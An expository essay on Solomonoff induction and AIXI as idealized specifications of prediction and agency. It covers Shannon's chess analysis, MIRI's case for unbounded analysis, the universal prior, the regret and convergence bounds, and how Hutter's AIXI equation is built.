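# What AIXI and Solomonoff Induction Specify, and What They Leave Out of the Problem of Intelligence

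## What does it mean to state the problem of intelligence precisely?

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are mathematical definitions of ideal reasoners. Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, defines a way to predict any sequence of observations that a computer program could produce. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards to define an agent that learns about an unknown world while trying to do well in it. No computer can run either of them. Researchers study them as exact specifications of the problem a general reasoner faces and of what it should compute if it had unlimited computing power. Whether they specify the right problem is disputed, and the dispute is easier to follow after a simpler example, usually chess.

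### From Poe to Deep Blue

In the early nineteenth century, audiences paid to watch the Turk, a mechanical figure that played chess against all comers. In his April 1836 essay *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside. He relied partly on close observation of the figure, but he also argued from principle that no machine could play chess. He compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Each step in a calculation follows from the one before, so gears can carry it out. Chess, Poe argued, has "no determinate progression" because no move follows necessarily from the position. Even if the machine's own moves did, the opponent's free choices would interrupt them.

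Poe had seen that the difficulty is that every position branches, but he lacked the idea that a machine can go through the branches one by one. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) supplied it. The machine lists every legal move, every reply, and so on, until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. (Every line ends because the rules stop a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.) The machine then works backwards from these endings. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is a draw. Once the machine has worked back to the present position, every available move has a label, and it plays one with the best label.

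Searching every line of play to the end of the game is infeasible. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about thirty legal moves, so a move and its reply give roughly a thousand possibilities and a forty-move game about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. He therefore proposed a second program, which looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula: nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn, with small corrections for factors such as mobility and weak pawns. Forty-seven years later, in May 1997, a machine of this general kind, Deep Blue, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, the machine evaluated 200 million positions a second and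 used a better scoring formula than the version that had lost to Kasparov a year earlier. Researchers had also developed new ideas in the intervening decades, such as alpha-beta pruning, a way to skip branches that cannot change the choice of move.

Stating a problem, solving it in principle, and solving it in practice are three separate achievements. Stating the problem means fixing the rules and what counts as winning, which chess players had done long before Poe. Solving it in principle means giving a procedure that would find the answer given enough time, as Shannon did. Solving it in practice means giving a procedure that a real machine can finish. Sometimes the same procedure does both. In Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, you can quickly tell who can force a win by writing the pile sizes in binary, and Shannon mentions a machine that already played it perfectly.

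Poe confused what a machine could do in principle with what it could do in practice. Discussing the Turk's occasional defeats, he argued that a true machine would always win, because whatever principle let it win one game would, with a little extension, let it win all of them. Shannon calls this a non sequitur. Poe was partly right, since one principle, tree search, covers both mediocre and perfect play, but extending it from one to the other would require searching 10^120 lines of play.

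### The parts of a specification

Shannon could take the rules of chess as given, but intelligence has no such rules, so anyone who wants to specify the problem has to supply their equivalent. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Nate Soares (2015) asks which environments are possible, how to score an agent in each one, and which distribution over environments to use in scoring it. He separately describes how the agent and the environment connect. The specification therefore has four parts: environments, interface, score and weighting.

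In chess all four are easy to fill in. An environment is whatever produces the agent's observations, in this case an opponent who obeys the rules, and the set of environments contains every possible way of playing the other side. The interface is the exchange of moves. Each turn the player receives a position and returns a legal move. Besides the pieces on the board, Shannon's definition of a position includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was, and how long ago someone last captured a piece or moved a pawn, because the legality of some moves and the fifty-move rule depend on these facts. The score is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The problem is then to find a good policy, a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

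The weighting determines how much each environment counts when a policy does well in some and badly in others. Shannon's procedure does not need one because it assumes that the opponent always finds the reply that is worst for the player, so only the strongest opponent matters. This works because the rules of chess limit how much harm an opponent can do, but it does not work for a general reasoner. If the environments include every program, some give no reward whatever the agent does, so every policy scores zero in the worst case. Some environments therefore have to count for more than others, and Solomonoff and Hutter both use the universal prior, which gives more weight to short programs.

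### Programs, beliefs and choices

"Program" here means a program for a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. The machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one at a time, by following a finite table of rules. It is slow, but it can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input after finitely many steps. Shannon's perfect player is therefore computable, even though it may need an astronomical number of steps. Some well-defined functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether an arbitrary program will stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case.

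A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it. That description is a program, and its length in bits measures how much information it takes to specify the behaviour. A sequence of a million 1s has a very short program ("print 1 a million times"), while a record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the record. Since there are 2^N strings of N bits, any weighting that treats programs of equal length alike can give each N-bit program at most a 2^−N share of the total, so each long program gets very little weight.

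The weights matter because beliefs start from them. Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and an observer considers two hypotheses: that it always prints 1, and that it prints at random like a fair coin. The observer gives the constant device a probability of 1/4 and the random device 3/4. These starting probabilities are the prior. The device then prints 1, 1, 1, which was certain if it is constant and had a probability of 1/8 if it is random. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. Here the products are 1/4 × 1 and 3/4 × 1/8, so the posterior probabilities are 8/11 for the constant device and 3/11 for the random one. The probability that the next digit is a 1 has risen from 5/8 to 19/22, or about 86%.

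Suppose the observer can take or refuse a bet that pays 1 if the next digit is a 1 and loses 4 if it is a 0. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Refusing is always worth 0. Taking the bet is worth 5/8 − 4 × 3/8 = −7/8 before the first digit and 19/22 − 4 × 3/22 = 7/22 after three 1s. An expected-utility maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it refuses the bet at the start and accepts it after three 1s.

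*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that "maximize expected utility" does not fully specify rational action, because it leaves open which possible realities the agent considers, how probable each one is, and how a model of the world turns into a score. These gaps did not show in the example above because it supplied two hypotheses, a prior, and a table of payoffs. A specification of general reasoning has to fill them for an agent that could find itself almost anywhere.

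### Why analyse a machine that nobody can build?

Unbounded analysis means working out what a program should do with unlimited computing power before asking how to manage with less. Any procedure that works on a real computer also works on a bigger one, so a person who cannot name a procedure for an unlimited computer cannot name one for a real computer either, and more speed would not help. Suppose a theorist says that a chess program should pick the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and gives this quantity a Greek letter. The paper may look very formal, but a programmer could not write the function that returns ideal goodness, as they could write a search of Shannon's tree, because the theorist has not said how to compute it.

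The implication covers only procedures that somebody can state, and systems can work without anyone being able to say what they compute. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) himself says that evolution produced human minds without any model of how they work, and that, as far as he can tell, people could reach artificial general intelligence the same way, by brute optimization. The argument for unbounded analysis therefore has to be about understanding what one has built, since such a system could be built without that analysis.

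The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked on these questions, calls the growth of such understanding "deconfusion". He defines it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of a child, or a leading mathematician of 1700, who asks how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. Georg Cantor later developed a theory of infinite collections, and anyone who learns its concepts can now either answer such questions or see the mistake in them. Soares says MIRI's theoretical work is meant to clear up similar confusions about intelligence and about aligning it with human aims. He does not claim that the solutions would directly tell engineers how to build a safe system.

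Others have hoped for more from the same research. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates several cases for it that supporters and critics had confused. Under the deconfusion case, the research can succeed without ever producing a precise theory. The "precise specification" case requires a theory of rational agency exact enough to build at least one advanced agent from scratch. A stronger case requires a theory that could predict the behaviour of any agent, however opaque its workings. The distinction matters for Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which are hopeless as building plans but might still help people think clearly, even where they are wrong, provided that one can see exactly where the errors are.

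In 2015, Soares made the more demanding argument that, to justify high confidence that a smarter-than-human system will perform well, it is important to understand theoretically the formal problem it is meant to solve. Soares and Fallenstein divide this understanding into knowing precisely what the problem is and knowing why this particular system should be expected to solve it. Only the problem can be studied before the system exists. They add that it would be hard to justify trust in a rule of thumb for chess without the concepts of trees and backtracking.

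Ten thousand test games would seem to justify a good deal of trust in a chess program without any theory, because the next game will be much like the others. But Soares and Fallenstein are worried about systems that meet situations unlike their tests, and they cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, was supposed to make an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant. The example supports the claim that testing can mislead more than it supports the claim that a formal statement of the problem would have helped. The radio would presumably have satisfied an exact definition of "oscillator", so the statement would have had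 to cover the surroundings as well.

Unbounded analysis can also go wrong, by simplifying away what made the question hard. Suppose an agent is about to build a successor at least as capable as itself and wants grounds for trusting it. An unbounded model might let the agent use unlimited computing power to simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would do. But an agent must be larger than anything it simulates in full, so the model covers only weaker successors and leaves out the original question of how to trust a system whose exact actions one cannot foresee.

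A theorist can also hide the hard part in a term that nobody knows how to compute. Suppose a formula describes an agent that interacts with the world only through its sensors and motors, and a critic objects that a real agent might drop an anvil on its own head. The theorist adds a quantity R, the expected utility of everything the agent's actions do to its own hardware. The formula now has a term for the problem, but nobody has said how to calculate R, so there is no longer a program to run, even on an unlimited computer. A paper that was suspiciously easy to write may contain either mistake. The usual remedy is to state what the model left out as a requirement for the next model.

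Soares criticizes Solomonoff induction for something like the first mistake. He says it handles the world by being larger than the world, since it contains a distribution over all Turing machines and assumes that one of them is the real environment. An embedded agent cannot do this, because it is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

### Infinite is more than very large

The comparison with chess also makes Solomonoff induction look easier to mechanise than it is. Shannon's full tree is enormous but finite, and a search two or three moves deep needs so little computation that a patient engineer could have built a machine to do it from Babbage's gears. The machine would have played badly, but it would have been enough to refute Poe. No machine can demonstrate Solomonoff induction in the same way, because the method weighs infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without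 producing another digit, and because of the halting problem no finite procedure can always tell which ones. A sceptic about mechanical reasoning can therefore answer that no possible machine does this, which was never true of chess. One can make the method finite, for instance by running every program of up to N bits for N steps. But for any N large enough to be interesting, this is likely to require more computation than any physically possible computer could perform, and a short program that has not yet printed anything may still change the predictions later.

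A solution in principle may also teach us little about how to build a practical one. For example, a program can sort a list by generating every possible ordering and keeping the one that is in order. This method is correct and defines what a sorting program must produce, but we learn almost nothing from it about how good sorting programs work. Practical chess programs did resemble the ideal program, which searches the whole game tree, except that they skipped most of the tree. Reasoning in general may be more like sorting, where practical methods look little like the solution in principle.

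Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, acknowledge that AIXI is uncomputable and consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the environments it deals with. They value it as an explanation because it makes them feel that they understand how an agent works when it is outside its world, as a player is outside a video game. They want the same kind of understanding of agents inside their world. Soares expects that even a correct statement of the embedded agent's problem would have an uncomputable solution, but he still wants it as a standard for judging programs that do run.

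This is a good answer to the objection that AIXI would take too much computation to run, since a model can explain something without being run. It is a weaker answer to the objection that AIXI assumes infinite computing power, because the explanation partly depends on that assumption. An agent that can out-compute every environment it considers never has to guess the result of a calculation it lacks the time to finish, and never has to predict itself or an equally powerful agent. If handling these cases is a central purpose of reasoning, then removing the infinite computing power changes the problem itself.

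## What prediction problem does Solomonoff induction solve?

In Solomonoff's problem, a reasoner observes an environment that produces one bit at a time. Before seeing each bit, the reasoner states a probability that it will be a 1. The reasoner cannot act on the environment or choose what to observe.

The problem is broad because bits can encode almost any evidence. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, begins with the number puzzle 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29. Each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it, so 47 comes next. The dialogue then moves on to a robot with a webcam. One frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, at 32 bits per pixel, takes about 66 million bits, and sixty frames a second make about 4 billion bits a second. Predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow then means assigning a probability to frames that show a sunrise.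 Nobody sorts the data into days and sunrises beforehand, so the predictor has to find the regularities in the raw stream.

### The task and its score

Soares states the task by filling in the parts of a specification one at a time. An environment is any Turing machine that writes bits on an output tape and never goes back to change them. Write M_t for the t-th bit that machine M writes, and A_t for the probability that predictor A, having seen the earlier bits, gave to a 1 at that step. The predictor's score on M is

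S_M(A) = Σ_t [ M_t log A_t + (1 − M_t) log(1 − A_t) ],

where the sum runs over every bit that M ever writes. One of the two terms is always zero, so each step adds the logarithm of the probability that A gave to the bit that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, a predictor that gave this bit a probability of 1/2 scores −1 for the step, and one that gave it 1/4 scores −2. A predictor that gave it zero scores minus infinity and can never recover. Many writers reverse the sign and speak of log loss, a cost measured in bits.

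If the chance of a 1 is 70%, a predictor minimizes its average log loss by stating 70% rather than a more extreme probability. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the predictor's total log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence.

The total score adds up the scores on all machines, with short machines counting for more:

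SI(A) = Σ_M 2^(−⟨M⟩) S_M(A),

where ⟨M⟩ is the number of bits needed to specify M to some fixed universal Turing machine, the reference machine. The weights determine what a predictor has to be good at. If one machine had all the weight, as Soares points out, the best predictor would simply have that machine's output built in, which is hardly learning.

The total can be minus infinity. A predictor that always answers 1/2, for example, loses one bit per step for ever on any machine that never stops writing. One can still find the best predictor by considering one history at a time. Let W(x) be the combined weight of all machines whose output begins with the string x. After observing x, the predictor's next probability p affects the total only through the expression

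W(x1) log p + W(x0) log(1 − p),

which is largest when p = W(x1) / (W(x0) + W(x1)). The best predictor therefore discards every machine that has contradicted the observations, and lets the rest vote on the next bit in proportion to their weights. This is Solomonoff induction in its simplest form. It is Bayes's rule with programs as the hypotheses and the universal prior, 2^−length, as their starting weights.

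The formula for p leaves out machines that write x and then never write another bit, because they produce no next bit to score. But Soares's own description of Solomonoff induction keeps them in the total, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than one. Both versions appear in the literature.

### A case with three hypotheses

Suppose only three hypotheses matter. "Always 1" starts with weight 1/8, as if its program were three bits long. "10 repeated" (101010...) starts with 1/16, and a fair coin with 1/4. The table shows the weights after each Bayesian update, without rescaling.

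| Observed so far | Always 1 | 10 repeated | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 | 0.83 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/32 | 0.90 |

In the second row the three weights add up to 5/16. "Always 1" contributes its full 1/8 to the prediction of another 1, the coin contributes half of its 1/8, and "10 repeated" contributes nothing. The total is 3/16, so the probability of another 1 is 3/16 divided by 5/16, or 0.60. Oddly, seeing a 1 has made another 1 less likely, because it lowered the weight of the coin but not of "10 repeated", which predicts a 0 next. The second 1 eliminates "10 repeated". Each further 1 halves the coin's weight without bringing it to zero, while a single 0 would eliminate "always 1" and leave only the coin. In the full version, other programs would also remain,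 such as one that prints 1110 over and over.

### From programs to probabilities

The table has already gone beyond the simple version, because a fair coin is not a machine that writes a fixed sequence. Making that step rigorous took about ten years, and Gács and Vitányi (2011) recount the history in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. At the University of Chicago, Solomonoff had known the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who taught an influential course on probability. In 1956 Solomonoff attended the Dartmouth summer conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organizers, suggested there that every mathematical problem has the form "find an input from which this machine computes that output". Solomonoff offered a counterexample: given the beginning of a sequence, predict how it continues. McCarthy wondered whether people who saw a machine produce the beginning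 and then continue wouldn't accept the rest as a reasonable extrapolation. The participants took the question no further at the conference.

Solomonoff's report of November 1960 turned this idea into a prior. It gave a sequence the probability 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence on a general-purpose computer. This rule had several faults. The probabilities of all strings add up to infinity, because there are 2^k strings of length k. Every probability is a power of two, so a prediction such as 0.60 is impossible. The rule also ignores every program except the shortest. In 1964 Solomonoff published *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, which proposed four models of induction and gave heuristic arguments that three of them were equivalent. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework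 in 1970 and 1971. Gács and Vitányi say that Levin was looking for a natural way to treat complexity and randomness, and was not responding to Solomonoff.

In the modern version the universal machine reads its program one bit at a time, writing output as it goes, and the program comes from coin flips. The probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, a paper of 2008, writes this as

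P(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of p in bits, and the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x but would not if p lost its last bit. This condition prevents double counting, and since the P(x) are now chances in a single experiment, the sum can no longer be infinite.

Feeding the machine coin flips also lets Solomonoff induction include random hypotheses. Suppose that the two bits 00 make the machine copy the rest of its input to its output. To print a given string of n bits this way, the program must be 00 followed by that string, so its weight is 2^−(n+2), or 1/4 × 2^−n. A fair-coin hypothesis with weight 1/4 contributes the same amount. Other programs can turn their random input into biased coins, noisy measurements or any other distribution that a program can compute. The copying program shows the basic reason why summing over deterministic programs gives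 the same answers as summing over programs that assign probabilities. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue has heard of this equivalence but cannot see why it holds.

The second way of writing the universal distribution is therefore a weighted average of hypotheses, which researchers call a mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ_i w(i) ν_i(x).

Here ν_i(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the string x, and w(i) is its prior weight. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, notes that the two forms agree up to a constant factor when w(i) = 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the length of the shortest program for hypothesis i. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports the sharper result that the two forms produce exactly the same set of distributions as the universal machine varies in the first and the computable weights vary in the second.

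The hypotheses in the mixture are the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure gives the empty string a value of at most 1, and it satisfies

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x)

for every string x. An ordinary probability distribution has an equals sign here, because something must come after x. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approach the value from below by better and better estimates, without ever indicating how far the current one falls short. The universal distribution has this property itself. One runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and whenever another of them turns out to print x, one adds its weight to the total.

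The inequality allows for programs that get stuck. Suppose the toy case also includes a program of weight 1/8 that prints a single 1 and then runs forever without printing anything else. After the first 1, the weights of the four remaining programs add up to 7/16. The programs that print another 1 still have a total weight of 3/16, and those that print a 0 have 2/16, so the predictions are 3/7 for a 1 and 2/7 for a 0. The missing 2/7 is the stuck program's share of the total weight.

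One of Solomonoff's 1964 models admitted only hypotheses that never get stuck, which is tidier, but the halting problem prevents any program from listing exactly those hypotheses. A program can list all machines, including those that get stuck. Levin's framework uses this list, even though the probabilities may then sum to less than one.

Solomonoff disliked the missing probability and always advocated rescaling the predictions for 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. In the example, rescaling turns 3/7 and 2/7 back into 0.60 and 0.40. According to Gács and Vitányi, he had a long technical argument about it with Levin and Robert Solovay. His best reason was that rescaling gives a smaller bound on the prediction error. However, the rescaled distribution is no longer lower semicomputable, which was the property that had made Levin's framework attractive. In a 2008 report, which he summarizes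 in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff showed that the expected total of the missing probability over all steps is at most k ln 2, where k is the complexity in bits of the distribution that generates the data.

Some have tried to give the missing probability a meaning, such as the chance that the universe ends at that step. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that a binary sequence can encode any prediction problem, since the sequence could then encode the end of the universe too. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device. That seems right, since programs that stop producing output are in the mixture only because nobody can filter them out.

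### The guarantee on every sequence

The main guarantee follows from the form of the mixture in three lines. Pick any hypothesis i, and let x be any finite sequence.

1. ξ(x) = Σ_j w(j) ν_j(x) ≥ w(i) ν_i(x), because no term in the sum is negative.
2. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign, −log ξ(x) ≤ −log ν_i(x) − log w(i).
3. Since minus the log of a sequence's probability is the total log loss on it, (loss of the mixture) − (loss of predictor i) ≤ −log w(i).

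The property in line 1 is called dominance. It means that the mixture assigns every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that hypothesis i assigns it. The difference in line 3 is the mixture's regret relative to hypothesis i, and it has an upper bound that does not grow with the length of the sequence. If hypothesis i has weight 2^−K, the bound is K bits.

In the toy case, "always 1" has weight 1/8, so the mixture can lose at most 3 bits more than "always 1" does on any sequence. On an endless run of 1s, "always 1" loses nothing. The mixture gives the successive bits probabilities of 0.71, 0.60, 0.83, 0.90 and so on. Their product falls towards 2/7, so the total loss approaches about 1.8 bits. This is below the 3-bit bound because the three weights add up to only 7/16 and the predictor rescales them to sum to 1.

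The derivation makes no assumption about the source of the sequence, which could be a program, a physical process that no program can imitate, or an adversary who knows how the predictor works. However, the guarantee only limits how much worse the mixture does than the predictors it combines. On a record of fair coin flips, every predictor, including the mixture, loses at least one bit per step on average.

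Sterkenburg compares this with an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. The regret bound makes this hope precise for log loss and all computable predictors. The comparison is flawed because the mixture is not computable, so it is not one of the methods it matches. The bound also doesn't guarantee convergence. A predictor converges on a sequence if its probability for the correct next bit approaches 1, and Sterkenburg notes that the mixture fails to converge on some sequences where a predictor in the pool does.

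### Convergence and the assumption behind it

Correct predictions are the probabilities given by μ, the distribution assumed to generate the data. Realizability is the assumption that μ is among the hypotheses, with a weight above zero. Solomonoff induction satisfies it whenever μ is computable, because the mixture contains every computable distribution.

Realizability turns the regret bound into a theorem about convergence. Take μ itself as predictor i, and average line 3 over the sequences that μ might generate. The mixture's average extra loss, compared with knowing the true probabilities from the start, is at most −ln w(μ), in units of natural logarithms. Whenever the mixture's probability for a 1 differs from the true one by d, the average extra loss at that step is at least 2d². The squared differences can therefore add up to no more than half of the allowance:

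E_μ Σ_t ( ξ(next bit is 1) − μ(next bit is 1) )² ≤ −½ ln w(μ) ≈ ½ K(μ) ln 2.

Here E_μ is the average over sequences drawn from μ, and K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Solomonoff published the theorem in 1978 for his rescaled distribution, using Levin's result that the universal distribution dominates every computable one. Péter Gács later proved a version with a larger bound that doesn't require rescaling.

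If a program of 1,000 bits describes the true distribution, the squared errors over an endless sequence add up to at most about 347 on average. Each error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 35,000. That bound is large for such a short program, but it is finite, so the predictions eventually stay within 0.1 of the true probabilities forever.

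Solomonoff concludes that the error at step n must fall faster than 1/n. Gács and Vitányi add that this holds if the expected error declines smoothly. Otherwise, the theorem allows errors larger than 1/n as long as they become rare enough. For example, if the squared error were 1/k² at step 2^k and zero at every other step, the total would be finite, even though the errors at those steps would be far larger than 1/n.

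Data drawn from a computable distribution can still be unpredictable. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The probability that the universal distribution assigns to the correct next bit approaches 1 for the digits of π and 1/2 for the random bits.

If μ has no weight in the mixture, the bound becomes −½ ln 0, which is infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The regret bound still holds, but it only compares the mixture with other predictors, all of which may be wrong. Realizability is therefore an assumption about the world. Solomonoff's version assumes only that the data come from some computable distribution. This is far weaker than what an ordinary statistical model assumes, but Sterkenburg rightly insists that it is still an inductive assumption, and a hard one to evaluate.

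### Learning without a fixed model

A statistician usually begins by choosing a model, for example that the data are tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next bit is 1 after m ones and n zeros is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule learns the bias, but it can never learn that the bits alternate, so its predictions on the sequence 101010... converge to 1/2.

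Laplace's rule is a short program that assigns probabilities, so Solomonoff's mixture contains it. Yudkowsky's dialogue supposes that the program takes 16 bits, which is a little optimistic. In that case, the total log loss of Solomonoff's predictor never exceeds that of Laplace's rule by more than 16 bits, even on real coin tosses, and on alternating bits the predictor soon does far better. The same argument covers any computable prior over computable hypotheses, because the average of their predictions, weighted by the prior, is also computable and so belongs to the mixture. One universal distribution can therefore replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions, and Vitányi's *A General System for Machine Learning* treats this result as the central achievement.

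The prior also distinguishes between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Compare "always 1" with "1 up to digit 812,346 and 0 after that". Both fit a run of 812,346 ones perfectly, so Bayes's rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged until the next digit arrives, and any reason to expect another 1 must come from their starting weights. Writing the number 812,346 into a program takes about 20 bits, which makes the second hypothesis roughly a million times less probable than the first. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits, although the numbers depend on the reference machine and philosophers dispute whether the preference accomplishes anything.

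Finally, the specification limits the disadvantage of starting without knowledge. Yudkowsky's dialogue treats a newborn's brain as a program of 75 megabytes, or 600 million bits, which already contains much information about the world. A Solomonoff predictor starts without this information, but its total disadvantage relative to the baby cannot exceed 600 million bits, plus a constant for the programming language. It loses one bit each time it gives half as much probability as the baby to what happens next. The webcam delivers about 124 million pixels a second, so the predictor could give half the baby's probability to every pixel for almost five seconds before reaching the limit. The bound therefore does not imply one character's conclusion that, after a single second of video, the predictor would be no more surprised than the baby by the vast majority of pixels in the next frame.

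The loss can also come late. Solomonoff considers a system that has answered algebra questions until its errors are small and then faces questions about linguistics, where its errors will jump. The theorem still holds because a source that produces correct answers in both subjects has a longer description than one that covers only algebra, so the bound was larger from the start. He adds that the complexity of the source is normally unknown, so a long run of good predictions does not show how much more loss the bound allows.

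## What problem does AIXI solve?

Solomonoff's predictor only watches, so it has nothing to decide. An agent needs a rule for choosing as well as a way of forming beliefs. The standard rule in economics and philosophy is to maximize expected utility, as in the earlier bet on the next digit. In general form, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) × U(outcome of a in state s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world.

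### A rule with three blanks

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to move onto a boat or stay in their home town. The boat will avoid storm damage only if it is seaworthy. Suppose they value living on an undamaged boat at 10, living on a damaged one at 0, and staying at 6. If they think the boat has an 80% chance of being seaworthy, moving has an expected utility of 8, so they should move. At 50%, moving has an expected utility of only 5, so they should stay. The rule of maximizing expected utility gives an answer only because someone has supplied the probabilities, the utilities, and a table of what would follow from each action.

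In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about the rule. Their agent ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not form a cycle. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third must not reverse the agent's preference between them. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. If the ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

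Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences among acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world, without using stated probabilities. If these preferences meet a longer list of conditions, they determine a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

Both theorems give a reason to use the rule, but a programmer would still have to fill in the blanks, because the theorems take preferences as given and derive the numbers from them. Someone who is certain that every boat leaks and wants storm damage can satisfy all the conditions. The table of outcomes is also an input, since Savage's theory defines an act as an assignment of an outcome to each state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived numbers need not match the agent's actual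 beliefs and desires.

The table of outcomes is the easiest missing piece to overlook. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that a deterministic program will take only one of its available actions, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another, at least when the program is part of the world it reasons about.

### How Hutter fills them

Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define well. He offers AIXI as such a definition. He first described it in 2000, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and gave it a full mathematical treatment in a 2005 book.

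The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action a_k, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept e_k. The percept consists of an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward r_k. In the simplest version, the interaction lasts m cycles.

To fill in the consequences of actions, Hutter treats an environment as a program q that takes a sequence of actions as input and returns a sequence of percepts:

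q(a_1 … a_k) = e_1 … e_k.

The environment program q must write each percept before it reads the agent's next action, so it cannot react to actions the agent has not yet taken. Running q on a different input shows what would follow from a different action. This works because the agent and the environment are separate machines, and neither can read or alter the other's working memory.

The utility of an agent's life is the sum of the rewards it receives. Whoever controls the environment can attach rewards to any task, much as a trainer uses treats with an animal. An agent that plays one chess game after another might receive 1 for each win and 0 at all other times. If Hutter had instead built a goal into the agent, it would have only that goal, and an agent that starts out knowing nothing could not understand a goal given in words. Whether rewards can represent what people actually want is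 a separate dispute.

Hutter uses the universal prior again for the probabilities, so a program q of ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). Mixtures of these deterministic programs also cover noisy environments, as they do in prediction.

### The equation

With the blanks filled in, AIXI's action in cycle k fits in one line:

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [ r_k + … + r_m ] Σ_{q : q(a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

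The AIXI equation is easiest to read from right to left, starting with one complete life, meaning a particular sequence of m actions and m percepts. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output those percepts given those actions. A complete life includes everything that has already happened, so a program that has ever given a wrong percept contributes nothing, and this is the only way AIXI learns. The square bracket contains the total reward in this life from cycle k onwards.

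The calculation starts with the agent's last cycle, m. For each possible last action, Σ_{e_m} multiplies the reward for each possible last percept by that percept's weight and adds up the results. Then max_{a_m} picks the action with the highest total. This gives a value to every possible history up to the end of cycle m − 1. The next sum and maximum do the same for cycle m − 1, assuming that the agent will choose its last action well. The calculation works outwards in this way until it reaches the present cycle, where argmax returns the best action instead of its value. AIXI takes that action, receives a percept, and starts again for the next cycle. The weights do not need to be rescaled into probabilities, because dividing all the totals by the same number does not change which one is highest.

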